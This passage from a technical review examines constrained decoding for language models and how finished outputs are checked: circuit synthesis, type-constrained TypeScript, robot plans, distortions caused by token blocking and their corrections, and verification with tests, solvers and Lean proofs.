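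The researchers tested the model on 10,240 new random circuits, with an average of 25.8 gates, and on 10,240 pieces of circuits from a 2023 design contest, with an average of 18.0. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on two ordinary formats, Boolean chains and AIGER, which list gates from the inputs. No output could exceed 200 tokens. In the table, "other failures" are mostly unfinished circuits, and every failure counts toward the average size as the original circuit:

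| Method | Random: not equivalent | Random: other failures | Random: average gates | Contest: not equivalent | Contest: other failures | Contest: average gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean chain, greedy | 5.07% | 0% | 15.25 | 11.26% | 0.10% | 17.24 |
| Boolean chain, beam search | 1.91% | 0% | 14.87 | 5.94% | 0.03% | 17.15 |
| AIGER, greedy | 4.32% | 0% | 15.14 | 7.77% | 0.58% | 17.19 |
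| AIGER, beam search | 1.71% | 0% | 14.86 | 3.99% | 0.25% | 17.12 |
| Circuit Transformer, no blocking | 2.59% | 0% | 14.95 | 6.54% | 0.02% | 17.13 |
| Circuit Transformer | 0% | 1.14% | 14.79 | 0% | 4.76% | 17.17 |
| Circuit Transformer, tree search | 0% | 0.17% | 13.73 | 0% | 2.63% | 16.73 |
| Resyn2 | 0% | 0% | 14.56 | 0% | 0% | 16.82 |

Beam search keeps the 128 most probable partial outputs and extends them in parallel. It more than halved the violations on random circuits, but 1.71 to 1.91 percent of the results still computed the wrong function. Widening the beam from 16 to 128 lowered that rate by only 0.14 to 0.25 percentage points. More probable circuits are more often correct, but they still need to be checked.

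In the run without blocking, the format alone, which writes each circuit from the output backward, reduced violations on random circuits to 2.59 percent. With greedy decoding, blocking changes only the outputs that would otherwise have broken equivalence. It apparently turned a little over half of these into valid circuits on the random set, and about a quarter on the contest set. The others were left unfinished because the decoder always allows another gate, and the model kept adding gates until it reached 200 tokens.

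An unfinished circuit is better than a wrong one because the failure is obvious and the user can keep the original circuit. Detecting an error in a circuit of normal length would require a separate equivalence check.

The last version of the model adds Monte Carlo tree search, which tries different tokens at a step, has the model complete the circuit from each one, and favors the choices that lead to fewer gates. Since every branch obeys the constraint, the search needs no penalty for wrong circuits and only has to minimize the number of gates. With 100 attempts per circuit, it produced a smaller circuit than Resyn2 in 47 percent of the random cases, although the model was trained on Resyn2's results. This version took about 2.1 seconds per circuit, versus 0.018 seconds for the model without search and 0.009 for Resyn2.

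### The price of exact equivalence

The engine checks every row of the truth table. Li and colleagues put the cost of each token at the order of

N × 2ᴺ × d

where N is the number of inputs and d is the depth of the placeholder, meaning the number of gates between it and the output. With eight inputs there are 256 rows, and the blocking took only 6 percent of the running time. With 20 inputs, N × 2ᴺ is about 10,000 times larger. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 64 inputs and a table of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows. Since circuit equivalence is coNP-complete, a fast test that works for every circuit is unlikely to exist.

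Sequence length is a separate limit. In a June 2024 follow-up, *Logic Synthesis with Generative Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues report that on one consumer computer they could train a model only for circuits of up to about 30 AND gates. They therefore applied it to small windows of larger circuits and replaced each window with a better one. The surrounding circuit never sends some combinations of signals to a window, so the engine can leave the outputs for those rows of the table unspecified, giving the model more valid designs to choose from.

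On 22 circuits of 12 to 95 gates, the best version removed an average of 30 percent of the gates, compared with 15 percent for a standard rewriting program and 21 percent for a conventional method that also used windows. A separate equivalence checker confirmed every result. But the best version took almost ten hours to reduce one circuit from 66 gates to 56, while the standard program reduced it to 61 in a hundredth of a second.

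The method doesn't simply extend to ordinary programs. A program that accepts text of any length has no finite truth table, some programs never stop, and no procedure can decide equivalence for all of them. Writing order is also an obstacle, because a circuit can grow from its output, with each missing part standing for any function of the inputs, whereas a language model usually writes a program from the first line. Halfway through a program, the outputs are nearly always still undetermined, so a test like the one for circuits would allow almost anything until the final lines. The test would then have to determine whether the remaining lines can still produce the right result, which is the original programming problem.

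### Types in programs

A more modest goal is to guarantee that a program compiles, but a grammar alone can't do this. In Mündler and colleagues' experiments with TypeScript, a widely used form of JavaScript, only 6 percent of compilation errors were syntax errors. The rest were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that takes text.

In one example from Mündler and colleagues, an unfinished program contains a variable, num, that holds a number, and then calls the function parseInt, which requires text. CodeLlama 34B completed the call as though num were text. The line is grammatical, but the compiler rejects it. Their engine tracks each variable's type and searches for operations that would turn what the model has written into the required type. Here it finds that adding ".toString()" converts the number to text. It blocks the invalid continuation, and the model generates the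 valid one.

The search gives a positive answer only when it has found a sequence of operations that works, so the engine never leads the model into a dead end. The search ignores very complicated types to make sure that it stops. The engine therefore blocks some programs that would compile, which is safer than allowing a dead end.

The researchers tested six open models with 2 billion to 34 billion parameters on two sets of programming problems. When the models wrote solutions from scratch, the method reduced the number that failed to compile from 292 to 94 out of about 3,800 on the first set, and from 248 to 117 out of about 2,300 on the second. Blocking only syntax errors would have left at least 259 and 233 failures. The comparison slightly favors the method, because the researchers used it only to redo programs that had failed to compile without it.

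Some programs still failed to compile, although the method is meant to guarantee that every finished program compiles. Some presumably reached the 300-second limit, after which the researchers counted the unfinished program as it stood. Other failures may come from differences between the engine and the official TypeScript compiler. The engine covers part of the language in about 11,000 lines of code, while the compiler has more than 427,000. The proof concerns a simplified language, so the guarantee for real programs depends on how closely that language matches TypeScript.

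### Plans for robots

A robot's plan must have the right format, and each action must be possible when the robot reaches it. For example, a robot can't put a plate in a closed dishwasher. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) enforces both kinds of rule. A single automaton could do this in principle, but it would need a state for every combination of a position in the text and a situation in the room. For a typical household task, the researchers calculate that it would need 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory.

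Meta-Ctrl uses two automata. One reads tokens and checks the format. The other reads whole actions, such as "open the dishwasher", and tracks what the robot is holding and which doors are open. Separating them makes their state counts add instead of multiplying, which leaves about 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes. The separation is exact as long as each sequence of actions corresponds to only one sequence of tokens, which the format automaton ensures.

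Meta-Ctrl also favors tokens that are more likely to lead to a valid plan. Computing this probability exactly is intractable, so Meta-Ctrl estimates it with a simpler statistical model. A poor estimate can make the plans worse but not invalid, because the estimate is zero whenever the automata allow no valid completion.

In one simulator, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters achieved the goal in 21.3 percent of tasks on its own and in 90.4 percent with Meta-Ctrl. When the researchers enforced only the format, 97.3 percent of the plans ran without an error, but only 1.4 percent achieved the goal. The model had drifted toward the shortest well-formed plans, which did nothing useful but still met the specification because it did not include the goal.

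Much of the good result came from the automata. A plain search through them, without a language model, achieved the goal in 83.8 percent of tasks, so the model added about 7 points. The model added more in a related test of listing intermediate goals, where search alone reached 72.5 percent and Meta-Ctrl reached 89.9 percent.

Even with the goal built into the constraints, success stayed below 100 percent, because the automata contain only the rules that someone has written down. In the first simulator, the prompt supplied 82 percent of the conditions that actions depend on. In a second, it supplied 24 percent, and the researchers added others from a public catalogue of objects and a few general rules. There, 89 percent of the plans ran without an error, but only 34 percent achieved the goal. Some of the added rules were too strict and excluded 17 percent of the benchmark's reference plans.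 When the automata allow no valid plan, Meta-Ctrl enforces only the format, so its full guarantee does not apply to those tasks.

On a real robot arm, all 60 of Meta-Ctrl's plans for three tasks met the encoded rules, compared with 3 of 60 from the model alone. The arm completed 51 of the 60 and failed on the rest because the robot misidentified an object or lost its grip. The automata start from the camera software's description of the scene, so if the software labels a closed lid as open, Meta-Ctrl can produce a plan that obeys every rule and still sends the arm into the lid.

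## How blocking tokens changes the content of answers

Blocking tokens keeps a finished output within the encoded rules, but it also changes which valid output the model produces. A record can pass every check and still hold the wrong answer. Part of this effect comes from arithmetic and would occur even with a perfect constraint engine. The rest depends on the prompt, the format and gaps in the engine, and researchers have debated that part since 2024.

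### One string in 17

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the arithmetic with strings of five bits. The model chooses each bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each of the 32 strings has probability 1/32. The rule allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, so 17 strings are valid. Exact conditioning keeps the valid strings equally likely, so 00000 has a probability of 1/17, or about 6 percent.

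With blocking, the decoder produces 00000 half the time. Both bits can begin a valid string, so it blocks nothing at the first position and draws 0 with probability 1/2. After a 0, it has to block 1 at the four remaining positions. Each of the other 16 valid strings has a probability of 1/32.

The error comes from ignoring the completion probabilities. If the model continued freely after a 0, it would produce a valid string only 1 time in 16. After a 1, it always would. Exact conditioning weights each first bit accordingly:

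| First bit | Model's probability | Completion probability | Product | Exact conditioning | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/32 | 16/17 | 1/2 |

Blocking takes into account only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach one. For a whole output x, it changes the model's probability P(x) to

P(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

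where Zₜ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at step t. For 00000, Z is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at the other four, so the probability rises from 1/32 to 1/2. The largest increases go to outputs that the model was least inclined to finish validly. Reddy and colleagues describe this as a "projection tax" that accumulates whenever the allowed tokens have little probability.

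In the formula, no Z exceeds 1, so blocking never makes a valid output less likely. If every output finishes within the length limit, the probability added to valid outputs equals the violation rate, which is 15/32 here. If a model breaks the rules once in a thousand outputs, blocking can therefore misplace at most a thousandth of the probability. The distortion can be large only when the model often breaks the rules, which is also when blocking is most useful.

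An example from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, shows the same effect in a program. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, needs a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The old function, matrix_rank, no longer exists in this version, and linalg.matrix_rank has replaced it. The table shows how likely a model was to write each name:

| Function | Exists in version 2.0 | Model alone | With blocking |
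|---|---|---|---|
| matrix_rank | No | 57.44% | 0% |
| linalg.matrix_rank | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| matrix_power | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The engine allows the token "matrix" because several existing functions start with it. After "matrix_", the model gives "rank" a probability of 99.59 percent, but the engine blocks that token, and most of its probability passes to "power". The program then calls a real function that raises a matrix to a power, which is not what the programmer needs. Exact conditioning would have preserved the model's 96 to 1 odds in favor of linalg.matrix_rank over matrix_power.

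### Corrections and their costs

Rejection sampling avoids the distortion completely, but it can take many attempts. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to write test scripts for SQLite, a database program. Only 2 of 500 outputs followed the required grammar, or about 250 attempts per valid script.

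Kanghee Park and colleagues introduced ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures) in 2024. It first assumes that every untried continuation is valid, then lowers its estimates of the chance of a valid output as it encounters blocked tokens. In the five-bit example, the first output is still 00000 half the time. After generating that string once, ASAp has encountered all four blocked bits and gives the string its correct probability of 1/17 from then on.

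Long texts have far too many paths for ASAp to work quickly. On the SQLite task, 100 outputs from ASAp were further from the correct probabilities than those from plain blocking. Someone who needs only one output gains nothing, because ASAp applies what it has learned only to later outputs.

**Markov chain Monte Carlo.** Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a valid output x written with blocking. Their program picks a point in it and rewrites everything after that point, again with blocking, to get a new output y. It replaces x with y with probability

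min(1, [P(y) × q(x | y)] / [P(x) × q(y | x)])

where q(y | x) is the probability of proposing y when the current output is x. The normalizing constant, which is so hard to compute, cancels out of this ratio.

Suppose the program in the five-bit example rewrites the whole string at each step. It always accepts a change from 00000 to another string, but accepts the reverse change only 1 time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 50 percent to 27 percent after one step, 6.9 percent after five and 5.9 percent after ten.

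The researchers tested the method on fuzzing, in which a program runs on many varied inputs to expose bugs. They generated 100 starting files with each method and ran the fuzzer five times for an hour each. With ten steps, the best version reached 33.7 percent of SQLite's code branches, compared with 28.3 percent for plain blocking and 29.9 percent for ASAp. With two steps, it did about as well as plain blocking. Each step can require the model to write almost a whole new output, so ten steps can take a lot of computation. The version with the best coverage was not the one closest to the model's own probabilities, so closeness alone doesn't explain the gain.

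AdapTrack backtracks to earlier choices while the output is still unfinished. In the PyTorch example, blocking "rank" lowers the correct probability of starting with "matrix" from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. AdapTrack therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of about 0.9 percent (0.55/60.46) and otherwise chooses a different first token. In the five-bit example, it gives 00000 a probability of exactly 1/17 on the first output. The proof covers the relative probabilities of outputs the program has explored, so it does not guarantee exact conditioning on every task.

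Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack on 419 functions that the machine-learning library TensorFlow moved to longer names in version 2. The prompt did not give the version, but the engine had the list of valid names. With greedy decoding, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B wrote the right name 6 percent of the time on its own, 11 percent with blocking and 51 percent with AdapTrack. The test was built to expose the problem, but the gain was also substantial on 1,000 real files from GitHub, where Qwen2.5 Coder 7B scored 35.6 percent with blocking and 49.3 percent with AdapTrack. Gains on general programming problems were smaller, at most about 5 percentage points on the first attempt. AdapTrack ran the model about 20 percent more often than blocking when the old names were valid and 60 percent more often when they were not.

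*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimates completion probabilities with a hidden Markov model, an older type of model with a fixed set of internal states, trained on two million samples from the language model. Combining the hidden Markov model with a finite automaton gives completion probabilities that are exact for the hidden Markov model and approximate for the language model. The method generates several outputs in parallel, drops those with low weights and copies those with high weights.

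They also test a simpler change, in which the engine blocks any token that leaves too little room to finish. In a test of function calls with a limit of 128 tokens, plain blocking left nearly 5 percent of JSON outputs invalid, and both new methods left none. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B wrote a database query that returned the right result:

| Method | 1 output | 4 in parallel | 8 in parallel |
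|---|---|---|---|
| Plain blocking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Blocking that allows for the length limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| The same with estimated completion probabilities | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from writing several outputs in parallel. With eight outputs, the estimates improve on the simpler change by only 0.1 points. On the function calls, the simpler change slowed generation by 10 percent relative to the model alone, while the estimates made it 3 to 10 times slower.

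**Parser-based correction.** SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, uses the engine's existing parser, which tracks the position in the grammar, and lexer, which tracks the current word or symbol. The researchers draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, record whether each is valid, and train a small model to predict validity from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. Training takes at most five minutes. During generation, the decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction, so a poor prediction can distort the content but can't let an invalid token through.

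On 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from exact conditioning was 0.165 for plain blocking, 0.351 for ASAp after 100 outputs and 0.038 for a simple version of SHIM. The average times per output were 3.0, 16.6 and 2.5 seconds, respectively. SHIM was probably faster than blocking because it avoided choices that led to long, forced endings. On one of four database queries, however, SHIM was further from exact conditioning than plain blocking. The researchers measured only probabilities, not whether the formulas or queries were right.

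### Reasoning inside a required format

Removing the distortion makes the output follow the model's own probabilities, which helps only if the model gives good answers high probability. Researchers also disagree about whether requiring a format makes the model reason worse.

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models solved problems less accurately when they had to reason inside a JSON record than in ordinary text. The company dottxt replied that year that the comparison was unfair. Later papers reached different conclusions about whether the lower accuracy came from blocking tokens or from the prompt that described the format.

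An example from Reddy and colleagues suggests another cause. The model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x and fill in a record whose only field was for the answer. With blocking, it wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. That is a correct intermediate result, but the record had no field for the steps that lead to the correct answer, 14.

One remedy is to let the model reason freely and start blocking tokens only when it reaches the final record. In March 2026, Reddy and colleagues proposed a related method. The model first writes a complete draft without constraints, then writes the record with blocking turned on and the draft included in its prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15.2 to 39.0 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 49.4 to 73.9 percent for one with 1.5 billion. Across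 six models and four data sets, the average rose from 32.9 to 43.5 percent.

A draft lets the model work through the problem and also makes the tokens of the required format more probable, so the gain from drafting doesn't measure the harm done by blocking alone. Measuring that harm requires comparing answers to the same prompt, in the same format, with and without blocking.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues made this comparison in October 2026 with open models of 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They also prove that blocking can't lower expected accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and any earlier reasoning stay the same, the engine allows the correct answer, and answers in the wrong format count as wrong. The proof uses the formula from the five-bit example, under which blocking never makes a valid answer less likely. The correct answer becomes more likely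 if the engine blocks a token with positive probability at any step in generating that answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K. With blocking, the engine also required each answer to be a non-negative whole number:

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, no blocking | Reasoning inside JSON, blocking | Reasoning before JSON, no blocking | Reasoning before JSON, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
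| Llama 3 8B | 42.1 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 86.7 | 82.9 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.7 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.2 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 93.9 |

Blocking helped in every pair. The required format could still do harm, since Llama 3 scored 6 points higher when it reasoned before writing the record, even with blocking in both cases. Some of the largest gains depend on strict scoring. Gemma 2 scored zero because almost none of its records could be parsed. Such failures often occurred because the model wrapped a correct record in code-block markers, which many applications remove.

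Nguyen and colleagues also separated rules about format from rules about the answer. One task was to join the last letters of four names. When Llama 3 8B reasoned before writing the record, enforcing JSON left its score at 53.6 percent. Adding a rule that the answer have exactly four letters raised it to 71.0 percent. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", and the four-letter rule led it to write "oyaa". This kind of gain is possible only when the specification includes information about the answer.

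Rules about the reasoning were less reliable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score on a set of competition problems by 6.6 points.

### When the engine rejects correct programs

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in June 2026. They applied the type-checking engine of Mündler and colleagues to TypeScript programs from six models, at three temperatures and with ten runs of each problem. The models nearly always solved more problems without blocking. The table gives results at a temperature of 0.1 on HumanEval, a set of 159 short programming problems:

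| Model | Passed all tests, no blocking | Passed all tests, blocking | Compiled, no blocking | Compiled, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

Biagiola and colleagues explain the losses by comparing three sets of programs: those the model is likely to write, those that are valid in the target language and those the engine allows. Blocking causes trouble when the model is likely to write valid programs that the engine rejects. Without blocking, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled. The engine would have rejected 982 of them, or 23 percent.

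In one of these programs, the model calls a function named isPalindrome and defines it further down. TypeScript permits this, but the engine accepts only functions that already exist at that point. With blocking, the model had already written "is", so it completed the name as isNaN, a built-in function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

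Mündler and colleagues had reported improvements with the same engine, but they used it only to redo programs that had failed to compile, so they kept correct programs even if the engine would have rejected them. Biagiola and colleagues used it on every program, including those the model would have written correctly without it.

Training models to write programs that the engine accepts raised Qwen2.5 32B's score with blocking from 72.3 to 77.6 percent, but the trained model scored 82.0 percent without blocking.

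A second experiment tested the explanation more directly. TOML is a simple format for configuration files, and the researchers wrote a grammar that allows every syntactically valid TOML file. They then made a stricter version that forbids the optional space before an equals sign. Any content can still be written without that space. The table gives the share of files that matched the reference answer:

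| Model | No blocking | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

For the largest model, forbidding one optional space removed 97 percent of its correct answers, mostly because generation timed out. Forbidding comments or a shorthand for nested keys had almost no effect. The loss depends on how likely the model is to produce the forbidden form, rather than how important that form looks to a person.

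The June and October papers are compatible. The TypeScript engine and the stricter TOML grammar reject correct outputs that the models often write, which violates a condition of Nguyen and colleagues' proof. The complete TOML grammar meets that condition, and with it, blocking helped two models and left the third's results unchanged. An engineer can test the condition by collecting correct outputs that the model wrote without blocking and counting how many the engine rejects.

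The proof also compares blocking only with the unaided model, so it does not rule out the distortion that AdapTrack corrects. On the TensorFlow functions, blocking did better than the unaided model but much worse than AdapTrack.

### Correct form and correct values

Even when blocking improves accuracy, a high rate of well-formed outputs says little about how many are right. Every result in this table comes from a run with blocking:

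| Model and task | Correct form | Correct content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, last letters of eight names, reasoning inside JSON | 100% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, the same task, reasoning before JSON | 100% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, the same task, reasoning before JSON | 99.9% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, TOML files | 93.4% | 41.3% |

The first three rows are from Nguyen and colleagues and the last is from Biagiola and colleagues. For the TOML files, "correct content" means an exact match with one reference answer, so some acceptable files may be counted as wrong. The first two rows have the same model, task and rate of correct form, but the share of right answers is more than eight times higher in one than in the other. A test that counted only valid records would rate the two methods as equal.

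Blocking can also remove signs that something is wrong. A three-letter answer to a question about four names is visibly incomplete, but forcing a fourth letter may hide the error. The problem is worse when the correct value doesn't exist. Suppose a schema requires a ten-digit telephone number, but the customer's message contains none. A model that would have left the field empty now has to invent a number, because every valid record contains one. If the schema also allows "unknown", the model can write a record that is both valid and true, though the schema doesn't force it to.

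## Checking finished outputs with tests, solvers and proofs

Constrained decoding works only where a program can test unfinished outputs. Finished outputs are usually easier to test, so a program can instead use rejection sampling, also called generate-and-check, in which the model generates complete outputs until one passes a checker. This method releases only valid outputs as long as the checker never passes an invalid one. It can require extra attempts, and sometimes the user gets no answer.

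### The number of attempts

Suppose each attempt is valid with probability p, independently of the others, and let E be the expected number of attempts. The program always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it then has to start again, so

E = 1 + (1 − p) × E

which gives E = 1/p. A model with p = 0.5 needs 2 attempts on average, and one with p = 0.001 needs 1,000. At one cent per attempt, a valid output costs 2 cents in the first case and 10 dollars in the second.

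The number of attempts needed varies a lot around the average. With p = 0.5, five attempts produce at least one valid output 97 percent of the time. With p = 0.001, even 1,000 attempts produce none 37 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of success requires 2,995. Any system with a limit on attempts therefore needs a way to report that it found no valid output.

The formula applies to repeated attempts at one prompt, and it can be far off if p is an average over many prompts. Suppose half of all requests have p = 0.999 and the other half have p = 0.001. The average success rate is 50 percent, so the formula gives an average of 2 attempts. The actual average is about 500, because nearly all the attempts go to the hard requests. Vasileva's tests showed a milder form of this when models had five attempts at each task.

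### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is sound if every output it accepts is valid, and complete if it accepts every valid output. Neither property is enough on its own, since a program can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

Checking a four-input circuit against all 16 rows of its truth table is sound and complete, while checking only five of those rows, chosen at random, is complete but unsound. The five-row check never rejects a correct circuit, but if a circuit is wrong only on the input 1101, the check passes it with probability 11/16.

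Incompleteness costs attempts. If a sound checker accepts only a share c of the valid outputs, the expected number of attempts rises from 1/p to 1/(p × c). Unsoundness can do more damage, especially with a weak model. If the checker wrongly accepts each invalid output with probability a, and accepts all valid ones, the share of released outputs that are invalid is

(1 − p) × a / (p + (1 − p) × a)

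If the checker accepts 1 percent of invalid outputs (a = 0.01) and half of the model's outputs are valid (p = 0.5), about 1 percent of released outputs are invalid. With the same checker and a weaker model (p = 0.001), the share is 91 percent, because the model produces about a thousand invalid outputs for every valid one and the checker accepts around ten of the invalid ones.

Because program equivalence is undecidable, a sound checker for it must sometimes reject a correct program or give up.

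### Checking that a faster program does the same thing

Rewriting a program to run faster is a useful case for comparing checkers, because the old program already specifies what the new one has to do. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three whole numbers, n, a and b. The slow program divides n by a, repeatedly subtracts b from the result until less than b remains, and returns the number of subtractions. The fast program returns n divided by a × b. All divisions round down. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the slow program gets 33, subtracts 4 eight times and returns 8. The fast program divides 100 by 12 and also returns 8.

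Each number has 64 bits, so there are about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations of inputs. Checkers differ in how many of them they cover:

| Kind of check | Inputs covered | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Those somebody tried | The result on any other input |
| Bounded check of a loop | All that need no more than a set number of passes | Results that need more passes |
| Translation validation without a bound | All inputs of the given size | The validator, or its model of the programming language |
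| Machine-checked proof | All inputs the theorem covers, often of every size | The proof checker, or the model of the language |

Translation validation means proving that one particular transformation produced a new program faithful to the old one. The alternative is to prove once that the program making the transformations is always correct, which is infeasible if that program is a language model.

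**Tests.** Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues (2026) rely on tests alone in *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation*. In their system, ACCLAIM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet works alongside a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions. The model rewrites C programs and the lower-level code that the compiler makes from them. Before it starts, it writes a script that generates 10 inputs to probe for errors and 5 of increasing size to measure speed. A rewrite passes if it gives the same output as the original program on all 15.

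On a sample of 100 programs, 51.4 percent of the rewrites passed. The final programs ran 1.25 times as fast, on average, as those from the compiler's strongest standard setting. Nobody knows how many of them fail on other inputs. If a rewrite fails on 5 percent of inputs and the 15 tests are chosen at random, it has a 46 percent chance of passing them all. Tests chosen to probe edge cases should catch more errors. But ACCLAIM keeps the fastest rewrite that passes, which can favor rewrites that are fast because they leave out a rare case. Mikek and colleagues acknowledge that tests can miss bugs, and suggest replacing them with translation validation.

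**Solvers.** Alive2 is a widely used validator for LLVM, a framework behind many compilers. It turns the old and new versions of a function into logical formulas and has a solver look for an input on which the new version is unfaithful to the old one. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the rewrite is correct for every input of the size checked, unless the function contains a loop. Alive2 checks only a fixed number of passes through a loop. With a limit of 10, it would miss an error that appears only on the 256th pass, such as an 8-bit counter returning to zero.

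"Faithful" here is slightly weaker than "equivalent". If the old function does something forbidden, such as dividing by zero, the new one may do anything. If the old function returns "poison", LLVM's marker for a meaningless result, the new one may return any value. In all other cases it must return the same value, and it must not introduce forbidden behavior.

*Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (Singh, Feng and Saha, 2026) uses Alive2 to check a language model's rewrites. The model is a version of Code Llama trained to imitate Wyvern, a hand-written optimizer that postpones a calculation until the program needs the result. When a rewrite fails to compile or Alive2 rejects it, the model receives the error message and tries again. On a test suite with more than 8,000 functions, 19 programs failed at first. Seventeen had only syntax errors, and the other two also behaved wrongly.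 All 19 passed after 2 to 9 rounds, averaging 5.3, and each check took about 2.5 milliseconds.

Singh and colleagues say Alive2 verifies equivalence for all inputs, but that claim is too strong for functions with loops. Their system also produced slower programs than Wyvern, with a mean running time of 0.218 seconds compared with 0.110, and only 9.8 percent of the benchmarks matched or beat Wyvern's speed. The model usually changed fewer functions than Wyvern. Alive2 can't correct this, because an unchanged function is always equivalent to the original.

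Trivet, a system by Liao and colleagues, uses machine-checked proofs in Lean instead of a solver. An ordinary program states the theorem that the new function is faithful to the old one, splits it into cases, proves the routine ones and leaves the rest for GPT-5.5 to prove.

For the program that counts subtractions, the most important gap calls for an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop. If x is the amount left and q is the count so far, the invariant is

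q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a × b)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the numerical example, it starts as 0 + 8 = 8 and becomes 1 + 7 = 8 after one subtraction. Each pass adds 1 to q and takes 1 from ⌊x/b⌋, so the sum never changes. At the end, x is smaller than b, ⌊x/b⌋ is 0, and q equals the result of the fast program. The argument holds for any number of passes, so no bound is necessary.

Trivet accepts a proof under four conditions:

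- Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepts it.
- It contains no placeholder for a missing step.
- It uses no assumptions beyond Lean's standard axioms.
- The model has not changed the two functions or the theorem.

Without the last three conditions, the model could skip the hard step, assume the conclusion or prove an easier theorem. While one branch of Trivet works on the proof, another has the model look for an input on which the new function is unfaithful. An ordinary program turns any such counterexample into a proof, which Lean also checks.

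Liao and colleagues tried Trivet on 74 valid and 74 invalid rewrites. It proved all the valid ones and refuted 73 of the invalid ones. Thirty of the valid rewrites had no loops and used numbers of a fixed size, so Alive2 could attempt them too. Alive2 proved 20 within the two-hour limit, while Trivet proved all 30. That comparison favors Trivet, because Liao and colleagues chose 15 of the 30 for being hard for solvers. On the other 15, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet took a median of nearly eight minutes.

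One rewrite that Alive2 could not check relies on simple arithmetic. If a program divides x by y, rounds down and multiplies by y again, the result is never more than x. For 32-bit numbers, Alive2 had no answer after two hours, while Trivet needed less than six minutes. Alive2's solver expands the division into a circuit of logic gates, which hides the algebra.

Splitting the theorem into cases beforehand helped a great deal. When GPT-5.5 had to write entire proofs by itself, it proved 47 of the 60 valid rewrites without loops. For those 47, each proof cost an average of $13.23, compared with $1.47 in Trivet.

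The one unsettled rewrite, which replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x × n, is invalid. If n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the product is poison. The model did not find this case in its five attempts, and Trivet returned no verdict. Tests with ordinary numbers could not have found it either, because the loop and the product agree on all of them.

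Trivet so far handles only whole-number operations that don't access memory, and only one simple kind of loop. Many of ACCLAIM's rewrites are outside these limits.

### Proving the rules of a translation

Verifying the translation of a large program into another language would need a great many separate proofs. In *ForTress*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to prove the translation rules correct instead. In their system, Claude Opus 5.5 writes general rules for turning Fortran, an old language that many scientific programs still use, into Python. An ordinary program applies the rules, so the same Fortran always becomes the same Python. For each rule, the model also drafts a formal claim that the rule preserves the program's behavior, then tries to prove or refute the claim in Lean.

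Fortran's rounding function, ANINT, shows why tests are not enough. It rounds halves away from zero, while np.round, its obvious counterpart in Python, rounds them to the nearest even number:

| Input | ANINT | np.round |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| −2.5 | −3 | −2 |

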